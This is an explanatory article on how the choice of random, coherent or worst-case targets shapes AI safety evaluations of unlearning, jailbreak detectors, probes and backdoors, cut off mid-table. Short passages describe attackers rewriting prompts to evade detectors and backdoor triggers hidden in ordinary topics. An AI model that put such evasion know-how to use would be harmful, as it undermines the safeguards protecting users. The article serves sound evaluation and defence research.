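# Random versus semantically coherent targets in AI safety evaluations

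## Random targets, coherent targets and why the difference matters

A safety evaluation is a test of whether an AI system, or a safeguard around it, behaves as its developers need it to. One evaluation may check whether a language model has lost the ability to explain how to make a toxin. Another may check whether a filter catches messages written to make a chatbot break its rules. Nobody can check every fact or message, so the evaluator has to pick some. The evaluator's choice can greatly change the result, and sometimes reverse it.

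A *target* is whatever an evaluator picks for a model to forget, a detector to catch, a defender to find or an overseer to judge. A *random target* is drawn from a pool in which every item is equally likely to be chosen. A *coherent target* is a group of items that share a meaning, such as a topic, a class of image, a person or a kind of attack. A *worst-case target* is a set found by searching for the items on which a method does worst.

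Coherent and worst-case targets are easy to confuse because evaluators choose both deliberately. They choose a coherent target by its meaning, before anyone runs the method, whereas a worst-case target depends on where the method fails. In *Challenging Forgets*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) searched image collections for the training pictures whose influence on a classifier is hardest to remove, using a criterion that doesn't refer to what a picture shows. In a collection of celebrity faces where blond hair is correlated with being a woman, the search returned a large share of blond women. They look like a coherent group, but they were included because such pictures are common and easy to learn, so a classifier can probably still label them correctly from the similar pictures that remain. A coherent target, by contrast, may be quite easy. For example, a detector can do well on a kind of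 attack missing from its training if the attack resembles familiar ones.

### Why a random sample resembles the rest of the pool

Random testing relies on *exchangeability*. A sequence of items is exchangeable if it is equally likely to turn up in any order. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines this formally: the random variables Z₁, …, Zₙ are exchangeable if, for every permutation σ of their positions, (Z₁, …, Zₙ) has the same joint distribution as (Z_σ(1), …, Z_σ(n)). Uniform sampling without replacement from a finite pool always produces an exchangeable sequence, whatever the pool contains. In a shuffled pack of cards, for example, the top ten cards differ from the other 42 only by chance.

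If a developer draws 900 prompts at random from a pool to train a detector, and then draws one more to test it, the test prompt is equally likely to hold any of the 901 ranks in length, word rarity or any other measure fixed in advance. Ignoring ties, its chance of being the longest is 1 in 901. A random test therefore measures how a method does on prompts similar to those it was trained on.

The test items can still be related to the training items. Exchangeable items all have the same distribution, but they need not be independent, as Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates point out. If a pool contains fifty variations on one trick, a random draw puts some on each side of the split, and nearly every variation in the test set closely resembles items in the training set.

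### A pool of twenty families

For example, a developer might have 1,000 attack prompts in 20 families of 50. The prompts in each family are variations on one trick and share a stock phrase that appears in no other family and in no harmless prompt. The developer wants to know how good a detector is, and will train it on 900 of the prompts and test it on the other 100.

If the developer picks the 100 test prompts at random, each family has on average five members in the test set and 45 in training. On average, about 44 of a test prompt's 49 relatives are in training. Even a crude detector that just stores the stock phrases from its training prompts and flags any message containing one would catch all 100 test attacks and flag no harmless prompts. Its AUC, the chance that it scores a random attack above a random harmless prompt, would be 1, the maximum.

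The developer could instead hold out two whole families. The test set still has 100 prompts and the training set still has 900, but no test prompt shares a family with a training prompt. None of the stored phrases appears in the test set, so the detector gives every attack the same score as every harmless message. Its AUC is 0.5, no better than guessing.

Repeating the random test does not help, because a thousand redraws would all give the same perfect score. A random draw could consist of two whole families, but only 190 of the roughly 6 × 10¹³⁹ possible test sets do, so in practice it never happens.

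A better detector that had learned something common to all attacks would do about equally well on both tests, so a wide gap between the two scores suggests that the detector depends on features of particular families. The family test's 100 prompts are a sample of only two tricks, and the score may depend heavily on which two are chosen. The usual remedy is to hold out every family in turn. If attackers only ever reuse the 20 known tricks, however, the perfect score is the right estimate and the family test's score is too low.

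Real collections of attack prompts have the same structure. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) assembled 17 datasets of prompts, of which six contained only malicious text and five only harmless text. Any feature that identifies one of these eleven datasets also identifies the label. A classifier can therefore learn that text formatted like Enron emails is safe and that text formatted like a certain jailbreak collection is not. Fomin's scores fell when whole datasets were kept out of training.

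### Unlearning, probes, backdoors and weak supervisors

Four kinds of safety work depend on such choices.

*Unlearning* means changing a trained model so that chosen training data or knowledge no longer affects it. The data to remove form the forget set, and the rest form the retain set. The usual standard is a model retrained from scratch without the forget set. Fan and colleagues note that retraining is often too expensive in practice, so researchers look for approximate methods.

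The selection rule changes what counts as success. A model retrained without a random forget set has still been trained on many similar items, so it should score about the same on the forget set as on fresh test data. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) turns this intuition into a formal bound. By contrast, a classifier retrained without any pictures of one person has no examples from which to learn that person's name. The selection rule also changes the test data. In the toolkit *SUPREME* (Andreou, Lanyon and colleagues, 2026), an evaluator who removes a whole class checks the result on new pictures of that class. A random sample has no corresponding new pictures, so the toolkit instead uses the training images that the method was supposed to remove.

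A *probe* is a small classifier whose input is a model's internal activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing a text. Developers use probes as detectors that need little compute, for instance to flag a malicious message before the model answers it. A probe can learn any feature that separates the classes in its training data, and that feature may not be malice.

A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a model, and its *trigger* is the input feature that activates it. The trigger might be an arbitrary string of characters or something meaningful, such as a mention of a particular company. A defender who can spot a string because it stands out from ordinary text may have no such clue when the trigger is an ordinary topic.

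A *weak supervisor* is a less capable model or person whose labels are used to train or judge a stronger model. Here the target is the set of the supervisor's mistakes. Suppose a supervisor gets 10% of its labels wrong. A student model has no rule to learn from the errors if they fall at random, but if they all concern one type of question, it can learn the error as though it were part of the task.

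### Average cases, new kinds of case and chosen cases

Much of the disagreement over whether an evaluation is "realistic" comes from running together three questions that call for different targets.

Random targets are right for measuring how well a method does on average over cases like those in the pool, in the same proportions. Of the selection rules, only random selection gives an unbiased estimate of that average without further assumptions.

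An evaluator may instead want to know how the method will do on a new kind of case, such as next year's jailbreak or a topic that nobody thought of during development. That requires keeping an entire coherent target out of training. Holding out one wording of a trick is a much milder test than holding out every version of it, so the evaluator has to decide which kind of novelty the method will face.

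Testing how a method does against someone who chooses the case requires a worst-case target. A detector that always catches 18 of the 20 families and never catches the other two would score about 90% on a random test. But an attacker who can try different families would soon settle on one of the two it misses, and from then on it would catch nothing. Neither the 90% nor the zero is an estimate for a twenty-first family. An attacker can also search outside the pool by rewriting a familiar prompt until the phrases a detector relies on are gone. For prompt attacks, Fomin treats a held-out dataset as a test of changed conditions and leaves adaptive attackers to a separate line of work, in which researchers have broken twelve recent defences. Finding a failure proves that a method does at least that badly in the worst case, but finding none may only mean that the search was poor.

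### How other sciences came to split data by group

Researchers outside AI safety ran into the same problem when they split their data into a part for fitting a model and a part for checking it. *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure* (Roberts, Bahn and colleagues, 2017) cites the statistician Stone's 1974 description of a cautious colleague who sets aside a random part of the sample and trusts it to give an unbiased result. That result can be biased when neighbouring observations resemble each other, as animal counts from adjacent sites or successive years do. Some ecologists therefore hold out whole regions, periods or herds. Chemists hold out every molecule with a given core skeleton, or train on old compounds and test on later ones. *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (2026) notes that the skeleton split deliberately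 breaks exchangeability. Statistical guarantees that rest on exchangeability then no longer hold.

In *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) give a clear hypothetical example of diagnosing Parkinson's disease from walking speed. Two healthy people walk at 1 and 0.4 metres per second, two patients walk at 0.6 and 0.2, and each person contributes ten records. If the records are split at random, the algorithm is right every time because it identifies each person by their speed. If whole people are held out, it is right about half the time. With real phone-sensor data on six everyday activities, random splitting gave an error of about 2% however many people the data covered. When whole people were held out, the error was 27% with two people, and about 7% with thirty people and more of them used for training.

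Saeb and colleagues' simulation matters more than the size of that gap, because a higher error estimate isn't necessarily more accurate. In the simulation, they could generate entirely new people and measure the real error, and the person-by-person split gave an estimate much closer to it.

The standard reference in language processing is *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues, 2020), which compared random splits with new samples of similar text on seven tasks. Random splits overestimated performance on the new samples in all seven. When the task was to detect whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, a system made 80% fewer errors than guessing under a random split and 45% fewer on new text. A component that helped a grammatical tagger on random splits made it significantly worse on new text. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*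 (2023) attributes part of the overestimate to sentences from the same document appearing in both the training and test data. Søgaard and colleagues also tried splits that made the training and test data as different as possible, but in four of the seven tasks even those overestimated performance on the new samples.

Some researchers dispute that grouping is always the solution. In Little, Varoquaux and colleagues (2017), *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al*, Little argues that records can cluster by person and still be independent draws from one population. A random split is then valid, while holding out people creates a difference between the training and test data that does not exist in the population as a whole. Little would run both splits and investigate an unexpected gap between their results as a sign of a confound. Roberts and colleagues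 similarly worry that holding out a whole region may also hold out a whole climate and so overstate the error for ordinary predictions.

These objections are fair, but the split should still match the intended use, as Saeb and colleagues argue in their title. A tool for diagnosing new patients needs to be tested on people not in its training data, while a tool for tracking one patient over time needs to be tested on that patient's later records.

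Deliberately difficult splits can lower accuracy sharply, but a clear difference between training and test texts does not guarantee a drop. In *Splytters*, Larson and Shah (2026) tried eight difficult ways of splitting on five text-classification datasets and saw accuracy fall by as much as 36.1 points relative to a random split. Two control splits, one of which spread each cluster of similar texts over both sides, changed accuracy by at most half a point. On a set of film-review sentences, however, one of the difficult splits put short sentences in training and long ones in the test. A classifier could tell the two groups apart with an AUC of 0.995, yet accuracy did not fall, as the model was about equally good at short and long sentences.

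## Image classifiers asked to forget random images, hard images or whole classes

Image classifiers are convenient for studying how the choice of forget set affects unlearning. Researchers can retrain a small classifier without the forget set in minutes, then compare the unlearned model with the retrained one it should imitate. They usually use ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, and CIFAR-10, a dataset of 60,000 tiny colour images in ten classes.

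### Distance from a retrained model

An unlearned classifier should do as well on the forget set as a model retrained without it, not as badly as possible. If the retrained model would recognise an ordinary photo of a frog from the other frogs it has seen, but the unlearned classifier mislabels it, the method has done something other than remove that photo's influence.

Training involves chance, so the strict goal is for unlearning to produce the same distribution of models as retraining. Checking this directly would take many training runs, so most studies compare a few summary measures instead.

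Fan and colleagues measure the error rate on the forget set, the accuracy on the retain set, the accuracy on new test pictures, and the share of the forget set that a membership inference attack classifies as unseen. The attack is a classifier that predicts from a model's confidence whether a picture was in the training data. For each measure, they take the absolute difference between the unlearned and the retrained model. The mean of the four differences is the method's average gap, and a gap of 0 means that the two models score the same on all four measures.

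For example, one method left an error rate of 1.48% on a random forget set, 3.80 points below the 5.28% from retraining. The attack classified 16.19% of the set as unseen, 3.33 points above the 12.86% after retraining. Accuracy was lower than after retraining by 0.02 points on the retain set and 0.43 points on the test set. These four gaps average 1.89 points.

### How well a retrained model should do on random images

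For a random forget set, the bound that Mavrothalassitis and colleagues give limits how likely a retrained model's accuracy on the removed pictures is to stray far from its test accuracy:

P(|test accuracy − forget accuracy| ≥ ε) ≤ 2exp(−2|F|ε²)

Here |F| is the number of pictures in the forget set and ε is any gap of interest. "Test accuracy" strictly means accuracy over the whole population the pictures come from, so a finite test set adds some sampling error of its own.

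With 5,000 pictures and a gap of 3 percentage points (ε = 0.03), the exponent is −2 × 5,000 × 0.0009 = −9. The bound is 2e⁻⁹, or about 0.00025, so a gap that large should occur in at most one random forget set in 4,000. With ten pictures, the bound is 1.96, which doesn't rule out any gap because no probability exceeds 1.

When Fan and colleagues removed a random tenth of the training data and retrained, the resulting models classified the removed pictures about as accurately as the test set. Accuracy was 94.7% on the removed pictures and 94.4% on the test set for CIFAR-10, 74.9% and 74.5% for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and 63.6% and 63.7% for Tiny ImageNet, which has 200.

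The bound is a problem for gradient ascent methods, which adjust a model to raise its loss on the forget set. If a method pushes accuracy on a random forget set well below test accuracy, it is almost certainly moving the model away from the retrained one. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues tried two such methods on CIFAR-10 and compared the predictions of 100 unlearned models with those of 100 retrained ones. Most runs either barely changed the model or ruined it. When the forget set was only ten random images, some runs seemed to succeed, but only with the right learning rate and stopping time, which a developer cannot identify without the retrained model to check against.

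The problem can also arise with forget sets that aren't random. The same researchers prove that, in a simplified logistic regression, ascent can produce a model that is further from the retrained model than the original was if the forget set is correlated with the retain set.

### The selection rule sets the goal

The bound holds only for random forget sets. Under other selection rules, the retrained model's accuracy on the forget set can be anywhere from zero to 100%. Accuracy is zero when a whole class is removed, as *Revisiting Machine Unlearning with Dimensional Alignment* (Seo, Kim and Han, 2024) reports for three image collections. The worst-case sets of Fan and colleagues are at the high end of that range. The researchers also ran their search in reverse to find an "easiest-case" set.

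| Forget set (CIFAR-10) | Retrained model's accuracy on it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Random tenth of the pictures | 94.7% | Fan and colleagues |
| One whole class | 0% | Seo and colleagues |
| Worst-case tenth | 100% | Fan and colleagues |
| Easiest-case tenth | 56.8% | Fan and colleagues |

Before unlearning, a classifier of this kind labels nearly all its training pictures correctly, so the table also shows how far a method has to lower accuracy on the forget set. The required drop is about 5 points for random pictures, nearly 100 points for a whole class, and zero for the worst-case set.

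### How the search for hard images works

Fan and colleagues give each training picture zᵢ a weight wᵢ, which is 1 if the picture is in the forget set and 0 otherwise. The search has two levels. The lower level unlearns the pictures currently selected, by raising the model's loss on them and lowering it on the rest, which produces a model θ(w). The upper level then changes the selection so as to minimise

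Σ wᵢ ℓ(θ(w); zᵢ) + γ‖w‖²

while keeping the size of the forget set fixed. Here ℓ is the unlearned model's loss on a picture, so the sum is small when the model still does well on exactly the pictures that the lower level tried to remove. The term with γ is a small addition that keeps the search stable.

During the search, each picture's weight can take any value between 0 and 1. An exact calculation would track how each change in the selection alters the unlearned model, which takes a lot of computation for a neural network. Fan and colleagues avoid this with a training rule that uses only the sign of each gradient. A tiny change in the selection almost never flips a sign, so its indirect effect on the model is zero. In effect, each round moves weight towards the pictures on which the current unlearned model has the lowest loss. The search usually settles within 20 rounds, and the pictures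 with the largest weights become the worst-case set.

Averaged over ten trials, ResNet-18 made no errors on these pictures when it was trained without them. Its test accuracy was 94.7%, slightly higher than the 94.4% it reached when trained without a random tenth of the data. Such a set can contain up to 34% of the training data before the retrained model starts to make mistakes on it. Sets found with one network were also hard to remove from other networks.

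### The ranking of methods reverses

Fan and colleagues then compared nine unlearning methods, using a tenth of CIFAR-10 as the forget set. Four of them train the model on wrong labels for the forget set: SalUn, random labelling, boundary expanding and boundary shrinking. SalUn also updates only the weights most sensitive to the forget set.

The other five methods do no relabelling. Fine-tuning continues training on the retain set, and the ℓ1-sparse method does the same while pushing weights towards zero. CF-k continues training only the last layer, and EU-k resets that layer and trains it again. SCRUB trains a copy of the model to match the original's outputs on the retain set and diverge from them on the forget set.

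| Method | Average gap, random set | Average gap, worst-case set | Average gap, easiest-case set |
|---|---|---|---|
| SalUn | 1.89 | 24.51 | 11.94 |
| Fine-tuning | 2.00 | 1.37 | 9.10 |
| ℓ1-sparse | 2.31 | 1.72 | 10.48 |
| EU-k | 4.04 | 3.28 | 21.90 |
| Boundary expanding | 4.28 | 34.70 | 17.77 |
| CF-k | 4.36 | 0.08 | 27.24 |
| Random labelling | 4.38 | 24.88 | 11.40 |
| Boundary shrinking | 6.84 | 37.22 | 16.94 |
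| SCRUB | 9.91 | 0.82 | – |

SalUn was the best method on random pictures but had a gap of 24.51 on the worst-case set. SCRUB rose from last place on random pictures to second on the worst-case set. All four relabelling methods did much worse on the worst-case set, while the other five improved. On CIFAR-100, SalUn again had the smallest gap on random pictures (8.9), but its gap rose to 35.4 on the worst-case set.

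On the worst-case set, leaving the model alone is nearly the right answer, because the original model and the retrained one both label those pictures correctly. CF-k comes first there because it hardly changes the model, so this result is weaker evidence than it seems that random tests pick the wrong winner. On the random set, CF-k's error rate was 0.02%, compared with 5.28% after retraining, so it had removed almost none of the pictures' influence. It still outranked three other methods on that set, which suggests that the random test also ranks methods that do very little too highly.

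Nearly all of SalUn's gap of 24.51 comes from the membership inference attack, which classified 96% of the forget set as unseen after SalUn and none of it after retraining. SalUn's error rate on the worst-case set was only 0.96%, and its accuracy elsewhere was within a point of the retrained model's. SalUn had made the model unsure about easy pictures that it still labelled correctly. This difference from retraining might help someone work out which pictures had been removed, but it is a much narrower fault than the size of the gap suggests. Boundary expanding did far more damage, leaving test accuracy more than 19 points below the retrained model's.

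SCRUB's last place on random images is less certain. Its error rate on them averaged 12.4% with a standard deviation of 19.8 points over ten trials, and its accuracy on the retain set varied by about as much. A few failed runs probably account for most of its gap.

The easiest-case set is a better test of whether a method removes anything. The retrained model gets 43% of these pictures wrong, so a method has to change the model a good deal to match it. CF-k came last of the eight methods tested, with a gap of 27.24. None did well, and even the best, fine-tuning, had a gap of 9.10. The reversal shows that the worst-case set penalises methods that change the model too much, while the easiest-case set penalises those that change it too little, so a developer who ran only one of the tests could easily choose a bad method.

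Researchers also disagree about what "hard to forget" should mean. Fan and colleagues suggest that retraining may be the wrong definition of exact unlearning if it cannot remove the influence of these pictures. Whether that is right depends on the purpose of unlearning. If someone wants their photo deleted, training a model without it meets the request, even if the model labels the photo correctly. If a developer wants the model to be unable to recognise a subject, the forget set has to cover the whole subject, because deleting a few redundant examples will never be enough.

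Fan and colleagues also ran their search over whole classes of ImageNet, a much larger collection. They removed 90% of the pictures in each of 100 classes, leaving a few so that the model kept an output for every class. After retraining, accuracy on the removed pictures was about 27% for random classes and 54% for the hard classes the search picked, which were mostly animals and insects. Coherent targets can therefore be easy or hard to remove, and testing randomly drawn classes shows only their average difficulty.

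Fan and colleagues also tried to make an image generator forget ten of 100 combinations of a subject and a painting style. The generator no longer produced accurate pictures for a random ten after unlearning them, but it still did for the worst-case ten, which included horses in the style of Van Gogh. This may be because the retained prompts include many other horses and other images in Van Gogh's style. Fan and colleagues did not search for worst-case forget sets in language models, though researchers have since built hard and easy forget sets for them.

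### Memorised and entangled images

In *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024) chose forget sets by properties that a developer can measure before unlearning. They also scored the original model, which makes their results easier to interpret.

The first property is memorisation. A picture's memorisation score is the chance that a model predicts its given label when trained with it, minus the chance when trained without it. An ordinary picture of a frog has a score near 0. A mislabelled or very unusual picture can have a score near 1, because a model predicts its given label only after training on it. Zhao and colleagues formed three forget sets of 3,000 CIFAR-10 pictures each, one with the lowest scores, one with the highest and one with the scores nearest 0.5.

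A method's score is the product of three terms, one each for the forget, retain and test sets. Each term is 1 minus the difference in accuracy between the unlearned and the retrained model on that set, so a perfect match scores 1.

| Method | Low memorisation | Medium memorisation | High memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, unchanged | 0.988 | 0.723 | 0.231 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.933 | 0.884 | 0.760 |
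| Random labelling | 0.709 | 0.548 | 0.877 |
| SalUn | 0.774 | 0.758 | 0.886 |

On the least memorised pictures, no method beat doing nothing. On the most memorised, doing nothing was worst and SalUn was best. The results agree with Fan and colleagues' finding that relabelling methods do badly on typical pictures, and offer a reason. Relabelling drives accuracy on the forget set below the retrained model's, which hurts when the retrained model would have got the pictures right and helps when it would have got them wrong. The two studies agree less closely at the other extreme, where SalUn came first for Zhao and colleagues but fourth of eight on Fan and colleagues' easiest-case set.

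The second property is entanglement, or how much the forget and retain sets overlap in the model's internal representation. Zhao and colleagues measure it in the last layer before the output. Their score divides the spread of pictures within each set by the distance of the two sets' centres from the overall centre, so a high score means that the sets are hard to tell apart. They formed low-, medium- and high-entanglement sets from pictures at different distances from the centre of the data, with scores of about 310, 1,077 and 1,612.

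On CIFAR-10, SalUn's rating fell from 0.783 on the low set to 0.618 on the high set, and random labelling's fell from 0.767 to 0.443. SCRUB's hardly changed (0.944 to 0.920). Zhao and colleagues argue that the first two ratings fell because training the model to mislabel a forgotten picture also makes it mislabel close neighbours in the retain set.

That may well be true of relabelling, but the evidence that entanglement makes unlearning harder in general is weaker. The average memorisation score also rises across the three sets, from 0.084 to 0.390, and the retrained model's accuracy on them falls from 95% to 77%. A method therefore has to change the model more on the highly entangled set, and memorisation alone could explain much of the extra difficulty. The least memorised pictures are also a counterexample, because leaving the model unchanged scores 0.988 on them even though their entanglement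 score is about 21,000, some 13 times that of the "high" set. As Zhao and colleagues argue, the two properties are distinct, because pictures in each entanglement set span the full range of memorisation scores. But separating their effects would require sets that differ in one property and match in the other.

Zhao and colleagues found that unlearning worked better when they grouped images by how strongly the model had memorised them. They built a forget set of 3,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, with a third from each of three levels of memorisation. Using fine-tuning to unlearn the whole set at once scored 0.849. Unlearning one memorisation level at a time raised the score to 0.937, but splitting the set into random thirds lowered it to 0.712, so the improvement came from grouping pictures with similar memorisation levels rather than from using smaller batches. They got the best score, 0.965, by doing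 nothing for the least memorised third, using fine-tuning for the middle third and using SalUn for the most memorised.

### Random sets may contain little to remove

Most pictures in a typical training set are barely memorised, so a random forget set consists mostly of pictures whose removal makes no difference. In *Rethinking Evaluation Methods for Machine Unlearning*, Wichert and Sikdar (2024) found that a model that has unlearned a random set is nearly always similar to the original. An evaluator then cannot tell whether the method removed anything or returned the model unchanged. When the forget set was larger, or consisted of training examples with a strong influence on the model, the unlearned models differed clearly from models retrained without the forget set.

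Mavrothalassitis and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they varied the forget set. On random pictures, gradient ascent brought the model somewhat closer to a retrained one but greatly reduced its accuracy. On a set of highly influential pictures, no run showed any sign of unlearning. On another set chosen by influence, some runs that alternated ascent with normal training succeeded without breaking the model. These runs removed 0.2% of the data using about a quarter of the computation of full retraining. Sets of influential pictures therefore differ in difficulty, and a test on one may not predict the result on another.

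Mavrothalassitis and colleagues argue that a good method should do no harm whatever forget set it receives, and random sets are still useful as an easy check for harm. They are a poor check for removal, because a method that does nothing can come close to passing. Adding the original model to every results table, as Zhao and colleagues do, would make this problem easy to see.

### Whole classes and the clusters that remain

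When the target is a whole class, a method that does nothing fails, because the original model's accuracy on the class is high and that of a model retrained without the class is zero. But Seo and colleagues found that a nearly trivial change is enough to pass. They retrained only the last layer of the original network, on a small sample of the remaining classes. Accuracy on the removed class fell from 92.9% to zero on CIFAR-10, and also fell to zero on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. The earlier layers, which turn a picture into the features that the last layer uses, were unchanged.

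Seo and colleagues therefore tested the features directly. They trained a new linear classifier on them, with labels for every class including the removed one, and measured how many new pictures of that class it identified. It identified 92.9% using features from the original CIFAR-10 network. It still identified 65.4% using features from a network retrained without the class, because features learned from the other nine classes also help to recognise the tenth. The target for an unlearning method is therefore 65.4%. The figure was 81.8% after fine-tuning, 74.7% after SCRUB and 66.4% after the researchers' own method.

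Seo and colleagues also grouped the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into 20 broad ones and removed single subclasses such as babies or rockets. This narrower target changes the goal again, because the retrained model can still learn the broad label from the other subclasses. A linear classifier trained to recognise subclasses identified 60.6% of the removed pictures from the original network's features and 49.2% from the retrained network's, so there was much less to remove than with a whole class of CIFAR-10.

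In *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, Kim, Cha and Kim (2025) found the same mismatch between outputs and features at a larger scale. They removed 100 random classes from an ImageNet classifier. Several recent methods came close to the retrained model in accuracy, but the internal features of all the unlearned models were more similar to the original model's than to the retrained model's. The methods also ranked differently by feature similarity than by accuracy.

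Kim and colleagues also object to choosing the classes at random. Features useful for a removed class may remain because other classes need them too, which makes it hard to tell whether the method has failed. They propose removing classes that resemble the task on which the evaluator will test the features. The retrained model's features should then differ substantially from the original's, and a method that leaves the original features unchanged should be easier to detect.

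*DECAF* (Le, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined what remains inside a network after class unlearning by removing one CIFAR-10 class and looking at the layer before the output. It reports that after several common unlearning methods, images of the forgotten class still form a tight cluster in that layer, so someone without labels could pick the class out. The paper's plot of a fine-tuned model shows such a cluster clearly, but that model still labelled 30.8% of the class correctly, so it had not finished forgetting the class.

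Le and colleagues' numerical evidence is too weak to rank the methods, because the differences are tiny and come from a single class. They sorted the features into nine clusters and then into ten, reasoning that ten should fit better if the removed class still has its own cluster. On one standard measure of fit, the change was +0.001 for fine-tuning, which they rate as unsafe. It was −0.004 for the retrained model and −0.002 for their own method, both of which they rate as safe. The change for gradient ascent was also negative, at −0.003, but they rate it as unsafe. A second measure did move the other way for gradient ascent.

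*Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (Habbati, Merlo and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence, repeating the experiment for ten classes. After unlearning a CIFAR-10 class by SalUn's procedure, the researchers tried to recognise it by comparing pictures with a prototype, a typical set of feature values for the class. They recovered the class about 52 percentage points more often than from a retrained model. On CIFAR-100 the recovery rate was close to the retrained model's, but only because retraining itself does little to erase such a narrow class. The same leftover information can therefore be a failure of unlearning in one dataset and the expected result in another, so it must be judged against a retrained model.

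Habbati and colleagues also cast doubt on the usual explanation of how SalUn works. They replaced the weights it selects with a random selection of the same size, and then with all the weights, keeping everything else the same. The class was equally recoverable in all three cases. On CIFAR-10, about 92% of the squared gradient from the forget set falls in the network's last layers before SalUn selects any weights, so all three versions change much the same part of the network. When the researchers froze those layers and forced the changes into earlier ones, the model's outputs still showed forgetting, but a linear classifier could still separate the removed class from the others.

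## Language models: which facts are chosen for removal

A fact in a language model is harder to isolate than a picture in CIFAR-10, which is one file with one label. Hundreds of training documents may state the same fact, and each may also contain facts that the model should keep. Anyone who assembles a forget set therefore has to choose both which facts to remove and which text represents them.

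Most studies use the removal targets supplied by a benchmark. TOFU contains 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Researchers train a model on all of them, then try to remove what it learned about some of the authors. WMDP uses multiple-choice questions to test whether a model still has hazardous knowledge of biology or cybersecurity, and supplies documents on those subjects as forget sets. In MUSE, the target is either the text of the Harry Potter books or a collection of news articles.

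Retraining a language model takes a lot of compute, so many studies omit the comparison with a retrained model and measure only how badly the model does on the target after unlearning. A method can score better on this measure by forgetting too much.

### A difficulty score based on circuits

In *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) kept the unlearning methods fixed and replaced TOFU's forget set with an easier one and a harder one. They chose the questions by comparing *circuits*, the sets of connections between a model's components that matter most for particular answers. They found each circuit by estimating how much the output would change if they replaced the signal on each connection.

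They start with the search that Fan and colleagues devised for images, and use it to find the TOFU questions that a simple unlearning method removes most and least easily. They repeat the process five times and keep the questions that turn up every time. The circuits of these two groups serve as reference points. For any other question, s_E is the similarity of its circuit to the easy reference and s_H its similarity to the hard one. The difficulty score is

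(1 − s_E) / ((1 − s_E) + (1 − s_H))

The score is 0 for a circuit that matches the easy reference and 1 for one that matches the hard reference. For example, if s_E is 0.9 and s_H is 0.7, the score is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25, so the question should be fairly easy to remove. A developer can compute the score before unlearning anything.

Cheng and colleagues tested four unlearning methods. GradDiff raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set. NPO treats the forget set as examples of bad answers and makes them less likely than they were in the original model. SimNPO is a simplified version of NPO. UNDIAL trains the model on its own earlier predictions, adjusted to make the words to be forgotten less likely. Efficacy, as reported below, is 100 minus the percentage overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones, and it was 22.0 before unlearning.

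| Method | Easy set | Default set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 50.4 | 43.4 | 33.2 |
| NPO | 57.9 | 54.0 | 35.7 |
| SimNPO | 67.3 | 65.5 | 47.9 |
| UNDIAL | 68.6 | 68.3 | 57.9 |
| Average | 61.1 | 57.8 | 43.7 |

The choice of questions matters about as much as the choice of method. NPO on the easy set does better than SimNPO on the hard set, although SimNPO is the better method on every set. The order of the four methods never changes, unlike in the image classifier tests. This may be partly because the measure used here doesn't penalize pushing a model past the point that retraining would have reached. The image rankings reversed when some methods did that. The gaps between methods do change, with NPO beating GradDiff by 10.6 points on the default set but by only 2.5 on the hard one.

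TOFU's default forget set in this experiment has 400 questions, equivalent to 20 complete authors. Although the set is coherent, Cheng and colleagues found that its difficulty scores are distributed much like those of the whole dataset. Choosing by author therefore gives about the same mix of difficulty as choosing at random, probably because all the authors are invented to a similar pattern. Real people differ far more in how often a training corpus mentions them, so this result may not apply to them.

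The hard set is a worst-case target but does not seem to be a coherent one. Cheng and colleagues listed the words most strongly associated with the easy and hard circuits and found no common topic in either list. This is weak evidence of incoherence, because every question in the dataset is about a writer. Several writers' names recur in the hard list, two of them 20 times each, so difficulty may still vary by writer.

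It is also doubtful that the score measures what the researchers call a difficulty "intrinsic" to each question. Its correlation with another difficulty measure, based on how much small changes to the model's weights affect an answer's probability, was −0.27, so questions that are hard by one measure are, if anything, slightly easy by the other. The score does hardly depend on the unlearning loss used in the initial search, since scores based on two different losses had a correlation of 0.76.

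### Records that a random draw will miss

Evaluations of unlearning for privacy requests usually draw the forget set at random. Wei, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning* that this makes unlearning look safer than it is. A random draw usually misses rare records, which models tend to memorise more strongly than common ones. In a collection of about 536,000 emails from the energy company Enron, for instance, Houston's area code appears 135,307 times and Allentown's once.

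The researchers took a random forget set of emails and made a second version in which they changed only the area code of each phone number, to Allentown's 484. They trained one model on each version, applied the same unlearning method to both, and tried to tell the removed emails from unseen ones. Their leakage measure is

(AUC after unlearning − AUC after retraining) / AUC after retraining

If the attack has an AUC of 0.6 on the unlearned model and 0.5 on a retrained one, the leakage is 0.2. Leakage was at least 20% higher for the rare version in most combinations of the six unlearning methods, three attacks, three datasets and two models.

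Since the text of each email is otherwise the same, the new area code must be responsible for any difference in results. But every altered email has the same new code, so the change makes the forget set more uniform as well as rarer. The experiment can't separate these two effects. Wei and colleagues also select real records with the rarest values and recommend reporting the worst result from the random, altered and rare sets.

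### Why 5% of a forget set can be enough

Within a coherent forget set, the exact choice of documents may hardly matter. In *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied two unlearning methods, NPO and RMU, to random fractions of the WMDP and MUSE forget sets. A *coreset* is a small part of a dataset that works as well as the whole. RMU pushes the model's internal representation of the forget texts towards random values.

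The table gives the percentage of WMDP test questions that the model got wrong. The questions have four options, so a model that guesses gets 75% wrong. The figures for random fractions are averages over five draws.

| Subject and method | No unlearning | Full forget set | Random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, RMU | 35.4 | 69.5 | 72.0 |
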